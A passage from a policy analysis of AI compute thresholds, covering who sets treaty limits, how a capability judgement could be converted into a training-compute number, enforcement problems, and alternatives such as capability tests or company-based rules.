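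A central body could test every country's models the same way, but under MIRI's draft only the United States and China would receive everything it learned. Other members might get a summary of the test results, and would have to accept a threshold based on evidence they couldn't check.

A successful ban also removes some of the evidence experts need to revise the threshold. If nobody may train a model above 10^24 FLOP, experts can't test what new models of that size would do. They could study older models, or larger ones the technical body allowed as exceptions for uses such as medicine. But neither would be a good guide to a general-purpose model trained with newer methods, so experts would find it easier to justify lowering the limit than raising it. They would also have to convert test results into an amount of compute, and none of the proposals explains how.

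#### Consent to a number nobody has seen

Experts may assess a danger correctly but lack the authority to decide how much of it a country should accept. Finke describes several ways a government could disagree with an expert council. For example, it could differ on how much mass unemployment matters relative to the risk of AI systems escaping human control, or it could be more or less cautious overall. Governments can foresee such disagreements, so they are less likely to join a treaty that gives the council the final decision.

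Supporters can reply that a state consents to later changes when it ratifies the treaty. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention accepted its procedure for changing annexes knowing that the other members might outvote them. This argument is good when the possible changes are small, but a state could ratify a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP and later find that the ban began at 10^22. To limit this problem, a treaty could let experts move the threshold only within a set range, perhaps a factor of ten in either direction, and require a vote of governments for any larger change.

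Finke considers having governments agree in advance on a list of safety problems, so that the council would judge only whether researchers had solved them. This would leave the political choice with governments, but a list written when they sign the treaty could omit the problem that turns out to matter most. Finke expects this trade-off to be general, because progress in research and society's resilience are hard to measure unambiguously.

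MIRI's draft gives vetoes only to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues justify this by arguing that these two countries lead in AI and that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to approve changes. Both points are reasonable, but they support leaving the decision to a few governments rather than to experts. Under the draft, experts can propose a threshold and impose it briefly, but the United States and China make the lasting decision.

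Something like MIRI's two vetoes may be unavoidable. Finke assumes that members have no technical means of switching off each other's AI chips, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A major power that strongly opposed an expert decision could then ignore it and accept the damage to its reputation. For the remaining members, the Montreal Protocol's procedure looks like a better compromise than the two vetoes, since experts provide the evidence and every government has a vote. But a two-thirds majority might be unable to make the United States or China obey.

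#### A number that only goes down

A state might accept expert control more readily if it expected the threshold to rise as well as fall. But if the aim is to hold capability constant, better training methods only push the threshold down. The burden of each reduction depends on what the treaty covers. Miotti and Wasil would prohibit possessing and using systems above the threshold as well as developing them, so lowering it could outlaw models that businesses already relied on. MIRI's limits apply to training, so lowering them would mainly affect future models.

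Repeated reductions also make a treaty harder to enforce. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) studied which enforcement measures in eight proposals would stop working as dangerous training took less compute. They concluded that governments could still monitor known chips and track new ones, but that finding hidden facilities would become intractable. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, that many chips could perform 10^24 operations in about three days. A site with a tenth as many chips, which satellites might miss, would need about a month.

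If the limit fell by a factor of three each year from 10^24 FLOP, it would be about 4 × 10^21 FLOP after five years, which is below the level at which MIRI's draft now requires any monitoring. The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, equivalent to 16 H100s, could perform that many operations in about a week at 40% of peak speed. Experts would then have to reduce the permitted size of unmonitored clusters too, as the draft allows, and inspectors would have many more places to check. A state might reasonably hesitate to accept a lower limit if it could no longer tell whether its rivals were complying.

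Finke expects AI companies to work hard to meet any condition for relaxing the limit, whether or not the risk has fallen, and thinks other groups might try to keep the restrictions after they are no longer needed. Experts who set the number would face lobbying from both. They might also lean towards caution to protect themselves, since people would blame them for a disaster but might never notice the benefits of a model that nobody was allowed to build.

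#### Rivals' suspicion of each other's institutes

Finally, governments have to believe that the experts are not working for a rival. The existing network of safety institutes is a poor start because its initial members did not include China. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists them as the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. Scholefield and colleagues consider Chinese membership essential to their treaty, but when they wrote in 2025, China had no official institute, only five organisations that together did similar work.

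China could easily see a threshold chosen by this network as an American attempt to hold back Chinese companies. Adding a Chinese institute would help, but American officials might then doubt that it could report a dangerous Chinese model against its own government's wishes. The same doubt applies to any institute that depends on a government for its budget and access to models. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states, but their proposal still leaves the threshold to the institutes.

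Scher and colleagues assume the distrust will last. Under their draft, the United States and China would each verify compliance independently, using their own intelligence agencies, and the technical body could not withhold information from either. This makes it harder for the technical body to deceive one side, but it requires sharing details of training runs that companies and armed forces would want to keep secret. Remote checks on the chips might eventually expose less, but Ansari finds that the hardware tools a treaty would need most are the least developed. Until those tools are ready, each government would have to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

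## Can an expert judgement of capability be turned into a compute number?

Experts can roughly convert a judgement about capability into an amount of training compute. The treaty proposals leave this step out, but experts can do it with simple arithmetic, using the known relationship between compute and benchmark scores. On real data, the result can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and by more if the capability is a single skill such as hacking. The method also assumes that models get their abilities mainly from training compute, which is less true than it was a few years ago.

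### The calculation

Suppose a group of experts agrees that models become dangerous at a certain level on some scale of capability. Call that level c*. A regulator can convert it into a threshold in four steps:

1. Agree on c*.
2. Collect models with known compute, release dates and capability scores, and fit a line through them.
3. Solve for the compute at which an average model reaches c*.
4. Subtract a safety margin, because some models do better than average.

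The fitted line is

c = a + b × log10(C) + d × t

where C is training compute and t is the time in years. A tenfold increase in compute adds b points of capability, and better methods add d points a year even if compute stays the same. The constant a sets the overall level. Real models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of s, and z determines how large a margin the regulator wants. The threshold T is then

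log10(T) = (c* − a − d × t − z × s) / b

With the invented values b = 10, d = 5, s = 4, z = 1.64, c* = 100 and a = −160, an average model initially reaches level 100 with 10^26 FLOP, because −160 + 10 × 26 = 100. The margin is 1.64 × 4 / 10, or about 0.66 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so the threshold is 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the central estimate divided by about 4.5. The threshold then falls by half an order of magnitude (d/b = 5/10) each year, to 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and 2.2 × 10^24 after two. This decline follows the earlier drift formula, with g equal to 10^(d/b), or about 3.2.

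If the scatter follows a bell curve, z = 1.64 means that a model exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of reaching c*, and a model at half the threshold has a chance below 1%. A regulator willing to accept a 20% chance at the threshold could set it by dividing the central estimate by only 2.2, while one that wanted a 1% chance would have to divide by 8.5. Experts can estimate a, b, d and s, but the acceptable chance of missing a dangerous model is a political decision.

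A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 covered models trained with enough compute to be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The final bill replaced this definition (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of three each year (g = 3), the draft would have covered models above about 1.1 × 10^25 operations by 2026. But it left each developer to do this conversion itself, so two companies with identical models could have reached different answers.

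### Choosing the scale and the level

The scale has to combine several tests, because a single benchmark soon becomes too easy. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn and colleagues show how a regulator could build such a scale. They took scores for 33 models on four benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores that best separates the models. A model's score is the weighted sum of its four results, minus 5.25. The weights are 3.27 for hard science questions (GPQA-diamond), 2.60 for broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro), 2.30 for mathematics (MATH-level-5) and 1.98 for programming (HumanEval). GPT-4o, their example of a reference model, scores 0.99, so c* would be 0.99. Dropping any one benchmark hardly changed the ranking of the models.

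However, the combined score accounts for only 69% of the variation in the results. Much of the rest is probably because models are good at different things. Ho and colleagues, who built the scale from 38 benchmarks, found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a software test than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse on an image-based test. Epoch AI, which maintains an updated version of the scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index, warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field. A protein-design model such as ESM3 could therefore help with a biological weapon and still score far below any general c*.

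Experts assessing a specific danger need a scale that measures the relevant abilities. Epoch AI publishes a separate index for cyber abilities, and it rates a model in a specialised field only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two relevant benchmarks. This rule avoids very noisy results but leaves fewer models to fit a line through.

Experts might find it easier to judge a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. "Can do a week of a skilled hacker's work" means more to most people than a score of 0.99. Ho and colleagues found that their scale predicted time horizons fairly well. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) relates time horizon directly to compute, but estimates the slope of that relationship from only two model families. The efficiency gain it implies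 could be anywhere from 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year.

The experts will have to rebuild any scale they choose often. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark once the three best models are within one percentage point of its maximum. Each replacement changes what a given score means, so the experts would have to work out c* again on the new scale. Otherwise the capability level the law targets could change without anyone deciding to change it.

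### How well does compute predict capability?

The answer depends on how many tasks a capability score covers. In 2024 the researcher David Owen found that compute could predict average performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, but not performance on individual tasks. Erben and colleagues draw the same distinction, but they describe even the relationship between compute and average scores as weak once post-training matters.

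In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested several predictors by fitting them to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. Across 38 models and six benchmarks, predictions based on compute were typically off by about 10 percentage points, compared with 15 for predictions based only on release date and 7 for those based on a general score from the other benchmarks.

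For frontier models alone, the release date predicted the benchmark better than compute did. Predicting a general score from the date, and then the benchmark from that score, gave an error of 8 points, compared with 10.5 when starting from compute. This makes sense because the date reflects both larger training runs and better methods. But a regulator can't use release dates to decide which of two models released on the same day needs testing, so the date can't replace compute in a threshold.

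Those results may also make compute look like a better legal measure than it is. Developers often train a small model on far more text than would be efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Pimpale and colleagues corrected for this by using the least compute that would have given the same prediction error. The AI Act's threshold is based on the operations a developer actually performed, without this correction.

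#### A conversion with real data

Mertens and colleagues fitted nearly the same equation to their 809 models, with an added term for each developer. They expressed scores on MMLU-Pro as log-odds, which suits percentages because it spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. Compute explained 32% of the differences in score across all the models, much less than among the best ones.

Suppose the experts set c* at 80% on this benchmark, after a correction for guessing. That is 1.386 in log-odds. For a model released by OpenAI between mid-2024 and early 2025, the fitted values give

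log10(C) = (1.386 + 21.10 − 0.692 − 0.805) / 0.789 ≈ 26.6

or about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Here 0.789 is the slope, −21.10 is the constant, and the other two numbers are the gains for the period and the developer. For Microsoft, which the fit rates as more efficient, the same score takes about 7 × 10^25, and for DeepSeek about 1.8 × 10^27. One judgement about capability has produced three numbers that differ by a factor of up to 27. The law needs a single number, so a cautious regulator would have to start from the most efficient developer.

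The safety margin comes on top of that. Among models from major developers, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th, even after Mertens and colleagues allowed for the developer and the release period. If these differences follow a bell curve, the margin would need to be about 11-fold to keep the chance of missing a model at 5%, compared with 4.5-fold in the invented example. On the mathematics benchmark, the gap was 186-fold and the margin would need to be about 29-fold. Applying an 11-fold margin to Microsoft's figure would put the threshold for the 80% score at about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly one-sixtieth of the central estimate for OpenAI.

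Another problem is that the slope seems to be lower for large models, and a threshold for the most advanced models depends on the slope for large ones. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 1.10 among the smaller models of major developers, but by only 0.47 among the larger ones. If large models scattered as widely as the rest, the lower slope would raise the margin from 11-fold to about 56-fold. With only 61 models in each group, neither slope is very certain.

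Models with similar estimated training compute can score very differently on Hobbhahn and colleagues' scale. The standard shortcut puts Llama 3.1 405B's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-4o. GPT-4o scores 0.99 on the scale, and Llama scores 0.52. A Mistral model scores 0.94, although neither of the Mistral models on Epoch AI's list used more than 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

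#### Short steps are safer than long ones

The conversion works much better when c* is close to the score of a model whose compute is known. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With their average slope, reaching GPT-5's score by GPT-4o's methods would take about 190 times as much compute as GPT-4o. But that slope is an average over three families of Llama models, and the slopes of the individual families give answers from about 80 to 1,500 times.

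If the experts instead chose a level only 0.1 points above GPT-4o, the range would be 1.6 to 2.3 times. A regulator could convert a judgement such as "slightly better than this model" into a compute number with some confidence. But treaty drafters would most want to convert danger levels well beyond current models, where the slope affects the result most.

The yearly term d has a similar weakness. The formula uses the same d at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements save more compute in larger runs.

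#### Gaps in the data

The fit needs reliable compute figures, and companies no longer publish them for most frontier models. Pimpale and colleagues dropped compute from their main forecasts for this reason. In a comment under its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI also says that compute data for closed models are much more limited, especially for recent ones. Mertens and colleagues had to use an outside website's estimates for large proprietary models. One of these was about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known run. Mertens and colleagues' main conclusions held without the website's estimates, but an error of that size at the top of the range could easily distort a threshold.

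The European Commission has better figures, because companies must notify it about models above 10^25 FLOP. But it doesn't automatically receive figures for smaller models, and the fit needs data from both sides of the threshold. Without the smaller models, the regulator would be fitting a line to a narrow range of compute, with little evidence about models just below the threshold.

More accurate counting would be of limited help. Erben and colleagues could compare the hardware method with the parameter-based method in 23 cases, and the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That difference is much smaller than the 41-fold spread in how well models use their compute.

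### When the capability tests are wrong

Hobbhahn and colleagues' table wrongly ranks DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 31st of 33, below a small Llama 2 model from 2023, because R1 kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, ranks fifth. The same small Llama 2 model is listed as scoring 73.3% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview. That score is almost certainly a mistake too. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the table a proof of concept and say that a real system would have to be much more rigorous.

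An official system would catch errors this obvious. It would be more likely to miss that a model with reasonably good results could do much better with the right tools. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools and got about 33% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The best public result with the same model was 62%, thanks to more elaborate tools and instructions written for the benchmark.

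Weak testing raises the threshold that the formula gives. Suppose that every score in the invented example is 8 points too low, but the experts set c* according to what models can really do. The fitted constant a is then also 8 points too low, and the threshold is too high by a factor of 10^(8/10), or about 6.3. The error largely cancels if the experts define c* by a reference model and test it in the same way as the others. This is a good argument for a reference model, and Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that they need only the differences between models, not each model's best possible performance. The error doesn't cancel if some models benefit more than others from better tools.

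Companies may also want low scores. Hobbhahn and colleagues think customers would discourage this, since a poor result makes a product look weak. The researchers would forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower a score, and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to detect it. If the regulator got a substantially better score with the methods a company claimed to have used, the regulator's score would count. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect cheating to be easier on tests where the model works as an agent, because the exact set-up is harder to prescribe than for question-and-answer tests.

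The opposite error happens when developers train their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Their models would then look more capable for their compute than they are, and the fitted threshold would be too low. Keeping test questions secret would help prevent this, but companies couldn't then use them to check their own models.

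### Capability that training compute misses

#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many problems and adjusts it to favour the attempts that earn a reward. Most of the recent gains in reasoning came from this stage, which follows pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports experiments that trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The researchers fitted a curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of training and used it to predict the next 8,000. The gains from reinforcement learning followed their own curve, and the researchers compared its ceiling and efficiency across training methods.

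A single term for total compute can't capture the effect of post-training on capability. DeepSeek-R1's developers spent about 20% of their compute on post-training, which made the total a quarter larger than pre-training alone. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points (b = 10), the formula predicts a gain of 10 × log10(1.25), or about one point. Erben and colleagues describe the actual improvement as disproportionately large. A regulator could fit separate terms for pre-training and reinforcement learning, but most companies don't publish how they divide their compute.

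Even that division wouldn't be enough, because how a developer spends the reinforcement-learning budget also matters. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) keeps the budget roughly fixed and compares ways of dividing it among a larger model, more attempts at each problem, more learning and better feedback.

Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to decide which operations count. Erben and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took 10^11. Leaving out the search would have made the total about 540 times smaller. Erben and colleagues would include the search because the moves depended on the model's state at that moment and would have been much less useful for training another model.

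They think it is less clear whether to count the compute used by auxiliary models, which help train the main model, for example by grading its answers. In *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, the developer followed the Commission's hardware method and counted 32 extra chips that did this grading throughout each reinforcement-learning stage. If other developers leave such chips out, the regulator will compare totals that measure different things.

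#### Computation at the time of use

A model can often do better if it works on a problem for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. Both methods use more inference compute, which is the compute used to run a model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that neither the AI Act's threshold nor the one in Biden's executive order accounts for it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is normally efficient can replace about 100 times as much training compute. On suitable tasks, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26. This substitution works only within limits and varies between tasks.

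*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests approximating capability by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. In the formula, this means adding a term e × log10(I), where I is the inference compute per task:

log10(T) = (c* − a − d × t − z × s − e × log10(I)) / b

The regulator now can't calculate a training threshold without choosing a value for I, the inference compute. Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate implies that e is between about two-thirds of b and b, so assuming ten times more inference compute lowers the threshold by a factor of about 5 to 10. To choose I, experts would have to judge how much a dangerous user could afford to spend on a task, and they would have to revise I as computation gets cheaper. Assuming the user is a criminal with a small budget would give a much higher threshold than assuming it is a government.

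There is little data for fitting e. Mertens and colleagues left ten reasoning models out of their analysis because they didn't know how much compute those models used to answer. When they included these models, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, although it was still the largest factor.

#### Distillation and other ways to reuse a model

Distilled models also fall well above the fitted line, because they acquire abilities produced by another developer's compute or an earlier training run. Ho and colleagues excluded them before estimating how capability grows with compute. This makes the estimate cleaner, but a threshold based on it will be too high for distilled models.

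Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators should assume reusing an existing model can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. A distilled model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would then count as 3 × 10^25 FLOP. They propose a similar correction of 20% to 76% for model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it instead of starting again. For American law, they would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute.

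These corrections would close some obvious loopholes, but they are based on experiments that researchers designed for other purposes. They would also go out of date as methods changed, so experts would have to maintain several numbers instead of one. A company that reused somebody else's model might not know how much compute went into it.

### Hooker's critique and the reply

In 2024 the AI researcher Sara Hooker made the general case against these laws in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. In Ansari's summary, Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that capability also depends on how people use a model. Pistillo and Villalobos quote Hooker's complaint that many improvements are "completely ignored by compute thresholds" because they don't add to the total training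 compute.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised relevant problems but misjudged what the thresholds are for. They agree that capability tests track risk better than compute does, but they argue that a compute threshold can be crude because it is only an initial filter, and the capability tests that follow can correct its mistakes.

The reply is convincing for models above the threshold. It is much weaker for dangerous models below it, because nobody has to test them. Reinforcement learning, inference compute and distillation all increase the number of such models. The reply also doesn't work for a treaty that bans training above a certain amount of compute, because there is no later test to clear the model.

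Hooker's critique is harder to answer when lawmakers want the threshold to follow capability. A crude filter can work reasonably well even if it is wrong by a factor of ten, but a number meant to represent an expert finding loses much of its meaning with an error that large. Converting the finding into a compute number still keeps the main advantage that Heim and Koessler see in compute. Experts test existing models, and a developer can tell before training whether its next model will be above the threshold.

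### What would the alternatives need experts to update?

A regulator could skip the conversion and apply the capability test to each model, or it could apply its rules to companies instead of models. Either approach would avoid some problems with counting compute, but neither would work for long without being revised.

| Approach | What experts would have to update | What it would tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
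| Compute threshold converted from capability | c*, the fitted line, the safety margin and the counting rules | Unusually efficient or distilled models |
| Designation by capability | Benchmarks, reference model, pass marks and testing methods | Models that nobody has tested well |
| Rules for large companies | The size or spending limit, and which spending counts | Small companies with capable models |

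#### Testing each model

The EU can already designate individual models by capability. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in stages to make this cheaper to apply widely. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The others would take the science and mathematics benchmarks, and only those that reached 40% in science and 45% in mathematics would go on to the expensive tests of programming and agent work. These pass marks are illustrative, and experts would have to raise or replace them as models improved.

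They also suggest keeping each benchmark below about $1,000 to run and three days of one person's work to set up. At that price, even a small developer could test its model. A regulator could then use compute only to decide who has to take the first test. It could set a low threshold and wouldn't need to change it often. Setting the threshold too low would add only modest costs.

However, tests like these measure general ability, and somebody still has to decide whether that ability is dangerous. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* relies instead on evidence that the model could help with certain stages of developing a biological weapon. Gathering such evidence takes specialist work in each field. Some risks don't depend on high capability. For example, Röttger and colleagues point to biased models, which can become a risk to society because so many people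 use them. For those risks, a regulator would need to update a figure for the number of users rather than a benchmark.

#### Regulating the company

Doubts about compute had led to interest in company-based rules by early 2025, when LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) listed "developer-focused governance" among the options. Later that year, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying frontier AI rules to the large companies that develop it, with a company's spending on AI research and development as one possible test. SB 53 already uses company revenue in a similar way to decide which developers have heavier duties, but only among those that have also crossed the compute threshold.

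A spending test avoids most of the accounting problems. If distillation and inference both count as AI spending, a company can't get under the threshold by distilling a model or by moving compute from training to inference. The test also doesn't depend on where one model ends and the next begins, which Erben and colleagues expect to become harder to say as companies update their models continuously. And the company's accountants already track spending, whereas few people outside a laboratory can count the computing operations it uses.

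The evidence on frontier models partly supports this approach. If compute explains most of the performance of the best models, companies with large budgets will probably keep building them. The spending limit would still need regular revision, because prices change and each dollar buys more computation every year. Experts would also have to decide whether to count chips that a company rents to others, money that a partner spends on its behalf, or the cost of answering users' questions. Otherwise, a large company that mostly sells computing services might face duties meant for AI developers.

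Company size is a poor guide to which developers have older capabilities, because small developers can reach them with little compute. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers, but nearly 8,000-fold when they included small ones. A rule that covered only the companies that spend the most would have missed the developers responsible for most of that difference. Lawmakers worried about any model that reaches a fixed level of danger would still need a capability test or a compute threshold for the developers outside such a rule.
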